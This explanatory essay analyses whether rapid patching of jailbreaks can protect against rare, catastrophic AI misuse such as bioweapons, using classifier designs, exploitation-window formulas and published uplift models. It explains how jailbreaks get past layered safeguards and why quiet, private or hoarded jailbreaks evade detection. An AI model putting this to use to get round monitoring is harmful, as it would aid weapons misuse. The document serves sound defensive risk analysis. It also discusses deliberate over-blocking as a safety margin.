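# Rapid-response defence against low-volume, high-severity AI misuse

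## Jailbreaks, patches and two kinds of misuse

Companies that offer large language models to the public use training and filters to stop the models from helping with serious crimes, cyberattacks and weapons. Some users get past these safeguards with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that defeats them. A *patch* is any change to a model, filter or access rule that stops a known jailbreak. *Rapid response* means watching for new jailbreaks and patching them quickly after a few have been found. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has counted rapid response among its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons since 2025.

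How much a patch achieves depends on the kind of misuse. Spam and mass fraud are *scaled misuse*, in which harm adds up over many small acts, so a patch that arrives after a few days still prevents later acts. Help with a biological weapon is the standard example of *low-volume, high-severity misuse*, in which a few successful answers could contribute to very large harm, and a patch cannot remove answers the attacker has already copied.

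### The path of a request

When a user asks a chatbot for help with one step in making a biological weapon, the first safeguard is that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The model usually does refuse if the request is plainly worded, but refusal training alone gives little protection. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), widely known jailbreaks got round the refusals of most models of that time.

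Some developers therefore place classifiers around the model. A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair, one for requests and one for answers. The input classifier reads the whole request. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. A disguised question may get past the input classifier, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous content, which the output classifier can recognise. A user may also try to hide the answer from the output classifier by asking for it in code, but the team trained the input classifier to block such requests.

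The training examples came from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate many sample requests and answers, which the team translated, paraphrased and disguised to widen the coverage. To cover a new danger, the developer adds a category to the list and generates new examples. Anthropic has since moved to a two-stage design that sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation.

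Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and developers choose which mistake to favour. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, the general-release model it launched in June 2026, than for any earlier model. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the biology classifier, Anthropic routes it to a less capable model. This caution means more refusals for legitimate users and more computing for the developer. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested for everyday use raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic exempts some organisations from these filters after vetting their legitimacy and security.

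If a request gets through every layer, the user has the answer within moments, and the developer can only respond afterwards. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored exchanges, which it calls offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that these monitors "do not enable us to intervene right away in specific cases". They also work only if the exchanges are kept. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data, and VKTR, a trade outlet, reported that the rule covers all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Business customers dislike such rules. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic introduced safeguards for enterprises that it says can match the privacy of keeping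 no data while still letting it police misuse.

The last step is to act against the person misusing the model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a way to do this for a model with strong biological knowledge. Specialists would read the exchanges that automated monitors rank as most suspicious. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer the case to the FBI. The proposal depends on identity checks, because a banned user whose identity was never verified could open another account.

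### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Getting past one of these layers does not mean getting past the rest, and people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which left the separate classifiers in force. The company has an interest in a strict definition, but it is right that a filter can still cut off an answer after the model has started to give it.

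Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific information. Anyone who has such a jailbreak effectively has a model without safeguards.

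Anthropic has built its weapons safeguards around universal jailbreaks because a novice would need one to make a weapon. Someone without scientific training cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so the jailbreak has to produce accurate answers every time. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak also has to work on nearly every question that comes up along the way, whereas a narrow one would fail by the second or third. Finally, the answers have to be detailed, because textbook generalities are not enough for lab work.

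The reasoning is sound for novices but weaker for anyone else. In Anthropic's consultations, biosecurity experts described weapons development as difficult, skilled work that is prone to failure and often has one or more bottleneck steps. A trained person stuck at a single bottleneck might need only a narrow jailbreak that gets help with that step.

### Why developers patch

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers stop relying on a fixed defence to withstand every attack, and instead watch for successful attacks and adapt. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. They feared a repeat of computer vision, where ten years and thousands of papers on resisting adversarial inputs had produced little progress.

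Defences have improved since then but still don't stop every jailbreak. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers for chemical weapons, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight forbidden questions. Only four got answers to all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average, which is much more than a universal jailbreak had taken before. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that "perfect jailbreak resistance does not appear to be possible today", for any provider, and predicted that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic was protesting against an order that had forced it to withdraw the model over a reported jailbreak, so it had a motive to present jailbreaks as unavoidable. But it had said the same at the model's launch, and Peng and colleagues had started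 from the same premise two years earlier. Anthropic's stated strategy is to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to shut down quickly the ones that succeed.

Shutting one down takes a cycle of five steps: notice, confirm, fix, test and deploy.

Anthropic finds jailbreaks by reading its own logs, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and paying outsiders who report them. In 2025 its reward for a universal CBRN jailbreak ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Once a jailbreak is found, staff confirm that it works and judge how serious it is, which determines how fast the company responds. Because the industry has no agreed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic has drafted one.

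The usual fix is to retrain a classifier. One or two recorded examples of an attack are too few to learn from, so Peng and colleagues use a method they call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes hundreds of variations on each observed attack, aimed at different forbidden requests. The classifier then trains on these together with harmless queries. In their benchmark, this sharply reduced the success of the attacks and, to a lesser degree, of altered versions. Developers test the new classifier on innocent requests as well as attacks, because a classifier just retrained to catch an attack tends to block more of both. When Anthropic patched a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted more false alarms in routine coding work.

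Anthropic estimated the machine time at 30 to 40 minutes to produce a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it. Further delays, sometimes of days, follow before the classifier reaches users. In 2025 the company said it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days in total, but that responding to an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months. These are the company's own estimates, and they exclude the time during which an attacker uses a jailbreak before the company knows about it.

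Every step also requires the model to run on computers the developer controls. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The developer then has no logs to read and no account to close, and it cannot force an update onto copies that people already have. Redwood Research says its proposals do not help at all with such models. A determined user can also quickly remove the refusals built into an open-weight model. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports stripping the guardrails from DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open-weight model, while preserving the quality of its answers. Patching can therefore deny an attacker only the help that a hosted model gives beyond what the best downloadable one provides.

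### Two users of one jailbreak

Suppose two groups obtain the same universal jailbreak for a hosted model on the same day, and the developer patches it five days later. The first group, a fraud ring, uses the model to write thousands of tailored messages a day, and a small share of recipients send money. The second is a handful of people who want to make a weapon but lack the expertise. They ask a series of technical questions and save the answers.

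The patch immediately cuts off the fraud ring's supply of new messages, which its income depended on. From the sixth day the ring must find another jailbreak, switch to another model or go back to writing by hand. It did roughly five days' worth of harm with the model, and a faster patch would have reduced that. For the weapons group, the same patch may come in the middle of the work, when most of its questions are still unanswered, or after the group has stopped needing the model, in which case the patch prevents none of the help.

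In practice, unlike in the example, the two groups would face different filters, because developers keep their strictest classifiers for the gravest harms. Anthropic's list of topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers includes fraud and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of the topics on that list.

A Redwood Research essay gives rough numbers for the contrast, using large-scale cybercrime instead of fraud. Keeping criminals under 100,000 queries might be enough to hold the damage from cybercrime below $100 million, whereas just hundreds of queries about a biological weapon could be too many. These are guesses, and the author disclaims expertise in biosecurity. In a footnote, the author allows for a worse case in which between 1 and 30 very good answers would be dangerous. The author doubts that so few would help much, but calls the question a possible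 crux.

Peng and colleagues, who proposed rapid response, wrote that it may be inadequate on its own where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. They expected it to work better where each failure is low-stakes, since the developer then has time to patch before much harm builds up. In their view, a key factor is whether the attacker needs to work with the jailbroken model over an extended period or needs only a few exchanges.

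Anthropic's safeguards rest on the first of these possibilities. The company assumes that a person seeking a weapon will need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, so a patch within days would cut off the help partway. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. It also leaves open that someone might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out more slowly without the model. Whether a patch that limits the fraud ring also limits the weapons group therefore depends on how long the group needs the jailbreak and how soon the developer notices users who make so few queries.

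## The argument that patching comes too late

Someone who thinks rapid response fails against weapons development can put the case in five premises.

1. A few successful answers give the attacker everything the attack needs from the model.
2. The attacker gets those answers before the developer detects and patches the jailbreak.
3. A patch cannot recall answers the model has already given.
4. Nothing later stops the attack.
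5. One completed attack is an unacceptable loss.

Therefore rapid response does not keep the risk acceptable.

The fourth premise has to cover police work, physical security, medical defences and the attacker's own mistakes. The argument also depends on the assumption that the model made a difference. If the attacker could have found the same answers in a library or got them from a downloadable model, the jailbreak gave no *uplift* (the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the model), and a faster patch would have changed nothing.

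The premises are too strong as certainties, since nobody knows that every attacker will finish before the patch, but the argument still works if they are treated as probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has an even chance of needing only a few answers, then an even chance of getting them before the patch, and then an even chance of meeting no later obstacle. One attempt in eight would succeed. No government would accept that rate for a pandemic weapon, although society tolerates a higher one for petty fraud. The probabilities are also linked, because an attacker who needs fewer answers usually finishes sooner and leaves less for a monitor to notice.

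### What advocates of rapid response concede

Both sides accept much of this. Discussing single harmful outputs in a passage headed "Low-Stakes Failures", Peng and colleagues write that "relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate". That concession applies only to using rapid response alone. Patching may also have an advantage that the same passage raises, because people may try out a jailbreak on mildly harmful requests, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before they use it for anything dangerous. A developer who notices the technique at that stage can patch it in time, although an attacker who knows this has a reason to skip the trial.

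Peng and colleagues built their benchmark on the third premise. They assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer only after the user has received it, for instance because human review is too slow to run while the model is writing. The first successful answers therefore always reach the user, and the benchmark measures how well the defence blocks later attempts. The large reductions in attack success that they report apply only to later uses of a jailbreak.

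*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly a developer must respond to a new threat. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks stay below a stated level, and this one concerns an imaginary developer that allows itself one month to respond. The paper simulates would-be attackers without expertise who start their projects at different times. When a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard at once, attackers who are already partway through their projects progress faster from that point. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so responding within a month is fast enough.

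That result depends on attacks being slow. The model counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They write that a month would be too long if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within a few days. They also consider this kind of safety case hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

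In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic similarly "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis any threat that does not involve weeks to months of interaction with a model. The company also expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a novice who needs a model's help for months would often be without it, while someone who needs it for a single afternoon could wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

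### Four properties behind one label

The label "low-volume, high-severity" combines four properties: the number of queries, the time they take, the size of the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. These can vary independently, though the standard example of a biological weapon makes it easy to assume that they go together.

The number of queries affects how much evidence a monitor has, but elapsed time determines whether a patch arrives before the attacker has finished. An attack that uses few queries isn't necessarily fast. A person in a laboratory might ask ten questions over six months, each prompted by a new failure, while an automated program might send a thousand requests in an hour.

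Whether a faster patch can help depends on how much harm a single misuse can do. Paul Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) helps explain why, although it is about AI systems that make bad decisions rather than people who misuse them. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, and k the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain the system on what went wrong. The damage before retraining is then at most ρ × k, and the situation is low-stakes only if that product is small compared with everything at stake.

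If a fraud ring sends 10,000 scam messages a day and each costs its recipient $1, a patch after five days leaves a loss of $50,000, and halving the delay halves the loss. But a faster patch reduces only k, which cannot fall below one decision. If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, ρ alone would be too large, and no patch would be fast enough to make the product acceptable.

Christiano measures the damage from a decision by assuming that the system behaves well afterwards, so ρ leaves out any damage that later good behaviour makes up for. In misuse, whether the answer can be taken back is a separate question from whether the harm can be undone. Nobody can take back an answer once the user has copied it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same point about dangerous capabilities and malware introduced online, which "can't be rolled back". Some harm can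 be undone, since a bank can sometimes return stolen money and a company can restore deleted files, but nobody can undo a death. A contributor to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restrictions on AI should depend on irreversibility. On that view, publishing a model's weights calls for a stricter test than offering hosted access, which a company can revoke.

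### Five test cases

Five cases show which of these properties the argument depends on. They have real counterparts in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cyber operations, scams and biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The entries in the table are rough judgements for comparison.

| Case | Successful answers needed | Time with a working jailbreak | Harm if it succeeds | Reversible? |
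|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous fact | One | Minutes | Very large if it was the last missing piece, otherwise little | No |
| Months of technical advice | Dozens or more | Weeks to months | Very large | No |
| An agent's intrusion in one session | Possibly thousands | Hours | Minor to severe, depending on the target | Partly: backups restore systems, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Ten thousand scam messages | Up to thousands | Hours to weeks | Small for most victims, large in total | Partly |
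| One tailored fraud against one victim | A few | Hours | Severe for the victim, small for society | Sometimes |

The argument is strongest when a model has revealed a single dangerous fact. A patch does nothing about the person who already has the fact, though it keeps it from later users unless the first one publishes it. Even in this case, the first premise is hard to satisfy, because one fact completes an attack only for someone who already has the materials, the skill and all the other knowledge, and who could not have found the fact elsewhere.

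Months of technical advice could do as much harm and would take far fewer queries than a spam campaign, so this too counts as low-volume, high-severity misuse. But the argument that patching comes too late fails here if the developer notices the misuse early. A patch in the first week would remove most of the help, provided the attacker had no other jailbreak.

The intrusion reverses that pattern. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps by itself. During an intrusion it may call on the model thousands of times, so the attack isn't low-volume, but it can finish in an afternoon, long before a patch that takes days. The harm also happens during the session, so there may be no time to intervene afterwards, as there is when a weapons group still has to build something after the model's last answer. A developer needs safeguards against such an attack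 that act while the session is running.

Patching works well against scam messages, although their high volume does not guarantee time to act. A program could have the model write ten thousand messages in an hour, and a patch the next day would protect none of the recipients. It would still stop the next batch, and society can absorb the loss from a single batch.

In the tailored fraud case, every premise of the argument may hold except the one that the loss is unacceptable. The patch comes too late for the victim, who may have lost a life's savings. A developer can still manage this kind of fraud by patching, because the total damage depends on how many victims the fraudsters reach before the jailbreak stops working. Calling the remaining loss acceptable is a judgement about society as a whole, and the victim would have good reason to reject it.

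Across the five cases, the number of answers matters less than the argument suggests. The intrusion needs thousands of answers but finishes before the patch arrives, while the patch interrupts the months of advice, which may need only dozens. A better version of the first two premises would be that the attacker can get all the necessary help while the jailbreak still works, whether that takes one answer or a thousand. The deciding factor is the *required access time*, which is how long the attacker needs a working jailbreak to get that help.

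### Objections to the premises

One objection to the claim that a few answers are enough is that building a weapon takes skill, and someone without that skill cannot list the right questions in advance, because many arise only when something goes wrong. Redwood Research also doubts that a model could usefully answer a very broad question about making such a weapon without much back and forth.

The attacker may also not be the first to find the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues consider it possible that most people who find jailbreaks are benevolent and use methods similar to those of attackers. If so, the developer may learn of the technique before anyone misuses it. An attacker who relies on a private jailbreak has to find it well before the bounty hunters and hobbyists who are also looking.

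A patch cannot take back an answer the model has already given. But that answer may be of little use if the jailbreak has made it vague or wrong and the patch stops the attacker from asking a follow-up question.

The premise that nothing later stops the attack is especially doubtful for weapons, because building one takes time. In that time, a company that reviews its records could identify the user and alert the police. The authorities would still have to act before the attack, and *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* sets the same condition for enforcement after detection.

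As for the premise about unacceptable loss, any useful technology carries some chance of disaster, so the reasonable test is how much harm to expect given the probabilities, not whether a catastrophe is possible.

### Insufficient or useless?

Critics of rapid response can conclude from this argument that rapid response is not enough on its own or, more strongly, that it is useless. Which conclusion follows depends partly on what counts as acceptable risk.

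Published standards allow some remaining risk of harm. Clymer and colleagues set a limit on expected harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It allows a developer to argue that its monitoring will stop or catch malicious users before they have done "an unacceptable scale of harm". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that using the model will not make individuals or small teams who might seek known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

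Under any of these tests, a patch counts only if it comes soon enough to change the outcome. If one attack would already cause an unacceptable scale of harm, OpenAI's monitors have to catch the user before the first attack succeeds. Anthropic's policy also calls for a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" with jailbreaks. A safeguard could meet that description and still fail for one afternoon, which would be long enough for some attackers. Such a failure would still count under the policy's broader test if it significantly raised the likelihood of catastrophe.

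The premises easily support the weak conclusion because they need to hold only some of the time. When the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small chance that a fast attacker finishes before the patch can push the expected harm over the limit. Peng and colleagues accept this conclusion, and Anthropic uses other safeguards alongside rapid response. In practice, a developer explaining why a model is safe to release cannot count a patch that takes five days as protection against an attack that needs the model for only one day. Classifiers, access checks and enforcement have to provide that protection.

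The strong conclusion does not follow even if all five premises are true of a particular attacker, because the patch may still stop others who have not finished by the time it arrives. These could include a group that is on the fourth of its forty questions, or one that would have bought the jailbreak a week later. If ten groups would each have used the jailbreak to carry out an attack and one finishes before the patch, the patch may prevent up to nine attacks, but the one it misses could still be a catastrophe.

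## The exploitation window and the harm expected in it

How many attackers finish before the patch depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. That period is the *exploitation window*, W. It consists of the *detection lag*, L, which runs from the jailbreak's first use until the developer notices it, and the *patch time*, P, which runs from then until a working fix is in place:

W = L + P

W varies from one jailbreak to the next. A careless user may expose one within an hour, while another may circulate privately for months. A developer's average W is therefore a poor guide to how often W is very long, and the two kinds of misuse depend on different parts of the distribution.

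A fraud ring does harm on every day the jailbreak works. If it does h dollars of harm a day, then

expected harm ≈ h × average W

Someone seeking a weapon either gets all the necessary help before the patch or does not. Let T be the required access time. Then

expected harm ≈ N × Pr(W > T) × Δp × D

N is the number of attackers who have the jailbreak, Pr(W > T) is the chance that the window outlasts T, Δp is the uplift (the added chance of success), and D is the damage a successful attack does. The developer's speed affects only Pr(W > T).

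Two imaginary developers show why average response time can mislead. The first closes every jailbreak after exactly eight days. The second closes nine out of ten after one day and the tenth after 71 days, which also averages eight. A fraud ring that does harm at a constant rate while a jailbreak is open does the same expected harm under both. An attack that needs 30 days never succeeds against the first developer but succeeds one time in ten against the second. An attack that needs two days always succeeds against the first but still only one time in ten against the second. Outsiders could not tell these developers apart if each published only its average response time.

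### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the detection lag follows an exponential distribution with a mean of seven days, which means that the developer has the same chance of noticing the jailbreak on each day that it is still unnoticed. The patch always takes one day, and the attack starts at the jailbreak's first use. The average window is then eight days, and for any T longer than the patch time,

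Pr(W > T) = e^(−(T − P) / mean L)

A fraud ring that does $0.5 million of harm a day costs its victims $4 million on average. The table shows what happens if the developer patches instantly or halves the average detection lag.

| | Expected fraud loss | 30-day attack finishes in the window | 2-day attack finishes in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lag 7 days, patch 1 day | $4 million | 1.6% | 87% |
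| Mean lag 7 days, instant patch | $3.5 million | 1.4% | 75% |
| Mean lag 3.5 days, patch 1 day | $2.25 million | 0.03% | 75% |

Halving the lag nearly halves the fraud and makes the 30-day attack about sixty times less likely to finish, but the two-day attack still has a three in four chance of finishing. If a patch took one day, the developer would have to notice jailbreaks within eight hours on average to push that chance below 5%. If it took two days or more, even instant detection wouldn't stop the two-day attack, because the attacker would finish before the patch was ready.

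A small percentage change can still be worth a lot. Suppose one attacker has the jailbreak, the model's help adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm from the two-day attack is then $87 million, and an instant patch lowers it to $75 million. That $12 million saving is more than twenty times what the same patch saves in fraud. The developer would have good reason to pay for the faster patch, but would still need another safeguard against the remaining $75 million.

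The worst case for the developer is an attack that starts when the jailbreak is first used. The attacker then has an 87% chance of completing a two-day attack. For someone who buys the jailbreak a week later, the chance falls to 32%, because the jailbreak may already have stopped working. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody doesn't face this risk of starting too late.

The example also assumes the same detection lag for every user of the jailbreak, which favours the developer. A fraud ring that sends thousands of requests may attract attention, but someone who asks ten questions gives the developer much less to notice. If both use the same jailbreak, the ring's traffic may lead the developer to patch it, which also cuts off the quieter user. But if the quieter user has a private jailbreak, the formula should not use the average lag measured on fraud rings.

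### Several jailbreaks a year

Attackers who miss one window can wait for the next. Suppose four new universal jailbreaks appear in a year, their windows never overlap, and the attacker obtains each one at its first use. The fraud loss quadruples to $16 million, and the chance that at least one window is long enough for the two-day attack rises to 99.97%. Instant patches would lower that chance only to 99.6%, so faster patching barely reduces a fast, patient attacker's chance of finding a long enough window within the year.

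The 30-day attack's chance of success depends on whether the attacker can carry progress over from one window to the next. If all the help has to come in one unbroken stretch, four jailbreaks raise that chance from 1.6% to 6%. But an attacker can keep notes and resume where the last patch interrupted the work. Such an attacker has an average of 32 days of access a year and a 49% chance of getting at least 30. Instant patches reduce that chance to 38%, and halving the average lag reduces it to 6%. Early detection is therefore valuable against slow attackers even when jailbreaks keep appearing.

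The slow case may be the realistic one for weapons, since Anthropic expects attackers to need weeks if not months of guidance. It also expects strong public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, which would allow 36 to 73 days of access a year.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that patching eventually exhausts the supply of jailbreaks if the number of possible attacks is finite, each open attack has at least some fixed chance of discovery in every round of testing, every repair works, and no later update undoes it. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one on a given day, the paper's formula guarantees 95% confidence that all are closed only after 991 days. But models keep gaining abilities, such as reading longer inputs, that open up new attacks. If the set of possible attacks grows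 without limit, the developer can eventually close any particular attack and still have another one open at every moment. The proof also assumes perfect repairs, and real patches may be less reliable.

### An uplift model in four equations

The window formula treats the model's help as all or nothing, although an attacker who loses access partway through keeps the answers already received. In their safety case for a hypothetical developer, Clymer and colleagues instead model the chance of success as increasing with the time an attacker invests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this uplift model as the link between tests of safeguards and estimates of overall risk.

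The attackers in the model are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The model needs three kinds of input.

The *time-cost curve*, p(t), gives the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t. Experts estimate one curve, p_none, for a world without the AI assistant and another, p_pre, for an assistant with no safeguards.

*Willingness to pay* describes how long novices persist. Most may give up after a month, while a few continue for a year. Clymer and colleagues represent this as a probability density over time, f(t).

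The *evasion cost*, E(r), is the total time an attacker spends getting r requests past the safeguards. To measure it, the developer pays a red team to attack its system. The team works through a list of harmful requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The developer uses a separate test to estimate how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and adds that to the total.

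The first equation defines uplift as the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant at all:

(1) U = R_post − R_none

The next two calculate those risks. Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The integral averages the chance of success over how long different novices persist:

(2) R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

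(3) R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The fourth equation supplies the missing curve, p_post, by stretching the unguarded one. If a novice would put Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the same progress takes longer by the evasion cost:

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Equation 2 in the paper has p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where the version above has p_none. This is almost certainly a misprint. The paper defines p_none for the case without an assistant but never uses it in an equation, and according to the accompanying text, the first step is to estimate the risk if the developer does not deploy the assistant.

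Suppose, for illustration, that novices make ten attempts a year, of which eight last one month and two last four months. Each month of work adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 3 points with an unguarded one. Four months of work with a guarded assistant achieve as much as one month with an unguarded one. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.08 with no assistant, 0.48 with an unguarded one and 0.12 with a guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years, and the uplift is that number multiplied by the damage from a successful attack. The misprinted equation 2 would instead give 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.36, and releasing the assistant would appear to prevent attacks.

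Even with the correct curve, the model can produce a negative uplift. If evading the safeguards takes long enough, equation 4 implies that novices who use the assistant do worse than those who never had one. A sensible attacker would stop using it, so a careful developer should count the uplift in that case as zero.

In the model, patching raises the evasion cost because an attacker who loses a jailbreak has to spend time finding another. The imaginary developer updates its classifiers and AI model every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the first update, which would make patching look useless. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch during the test after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. They suppose that experts have judged that a novice can't benefit from more than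 three answers a day, because the rest of the day goes on other work.

The test is fair only if that daily limit is right. A real attacker who could use thirty answers would have up to a full day to collect them, while the red team had to find a way past a new patch after every third answer. The model's formal assumptions include the same limit. The paper describes some of these assumptions as false but argues that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. For an attacker who collects answers first and does the practical work later, a cautious version would have to drop the daily limit.

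### What happens when a universal jailbreak appears

The paper's simulation uses these curves to test the one-month response time, which the paper calls arbitrary. Attackers advance along the slower, guarded curve until the universal jailbreak appears. The simulation then moves each attacker to the point on the unguarded curve that matches their chance of success so far, and they continue from there. In the invented case above, someone four months into a guarded attempt would move to the one-month point of the unguarded curve and then advance four times as fast.

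Averaged over many runs, the yearly rate of harm is constant before the jailbreak, rises quickly after it, and settles at a higher level. It crosses the developer's limit after three months.

Whether a one-month response is fast enough depends on when the month begins. The safety case counts the month from when the developer identifies the growing risk, but a footnote describes it as also including the time taken to notice the risk. If the month covers only patching, two months remain for detection, and a private jailbreak that went unnoticed for ten weeks would use up all of that time.

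The first extra attack could also come well before the crossing point. The limit applies to an average rate of harm, which starts rising as soon as the jailbreak appears, and an attacker who was nearly finished on that day might succeed within a week. A developer that wants to keep the average below a limit can accept this, but the three months offer little reassurance to one that regards a single success as intolerable.

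The paper's pseudo-code also double-counts an attacker's earlier progress after the jailbreak, adding it to a figure that already includes it. If the program behind the published graph does the same, the graph overstates the risk, and the true crossing would come later than three months.

The first of the simulation's three assumptions is that once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as useful as if it had never had any. This is cautious because real jailbreaks can make answers worse, in which case attackers would progress more slowly than in the simulation.

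The second is that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the current chance of success and the assistant available. This leaves out what the attacker is stuck on. Of two attackers who each have a 5% chance of success, one might be slowly learning the basics while the other has finished everything except a single step. The simulation speeds both up equally, but one good answer could take the second attacker most of the way at once. If many attackers are stuck on a single step, the risk would jump in the first days.

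The third assumption is that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing. A widely shared jailbreak could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and some attackers might prepare everything else and wait for one to appear. Others may hold a jailbreak back for a better model, according to the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*. Its author models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it. Each month of waiting risks that the jailbreak stops working, but also brings more capable models. If the jailbreak has a half-life of H months and models double in capability every τ months, the expected value of waiting m months is

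2^(−m/H) × (1 + m/τ)

and the best wait is H/ln 2 − τ months, or no wait at all if that is negative. The essay takes a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth saving for about 13 months, while one with a half-life of less than three months is worth using immediately.

The essay considers it reasonably likely, by analogy with software exploits, that well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, but it cites no observed case. If they do, attempts would cluster after the release of a powerful model instead of spreading evenly over the year, and the developer would have seen none of the techniques before. The same formula also supports rapid response, because a developer that keeps finding and closing jailbreaks shortens their half-life and makes hoarding them less attractive.

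None of these objections shows that the three-month figure is wrong for slow attacks, and some of them imply opposite corrections. But the uplift model leaves out attempts shorter than two weeks, so the two-day attack from the worked example would add nothing to its risk estimate, no matter how likely it was to succeed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Later models

Models published since then have added detail about attackers and damage, but most leave out time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate expected annual losses from cyberattacks. It combines the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage per success. Its estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the exploitation window never closes. These estimates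 could serve as the other factors in the low-volume formula, but Pr(W > T) would have to come from another source.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm attackers would have caused without AI. They represent access by a single multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open-weight models. For cyberattacks, they calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They chose the inputs themselves and present the result as a target for auditors to test, not a finding about any real system.

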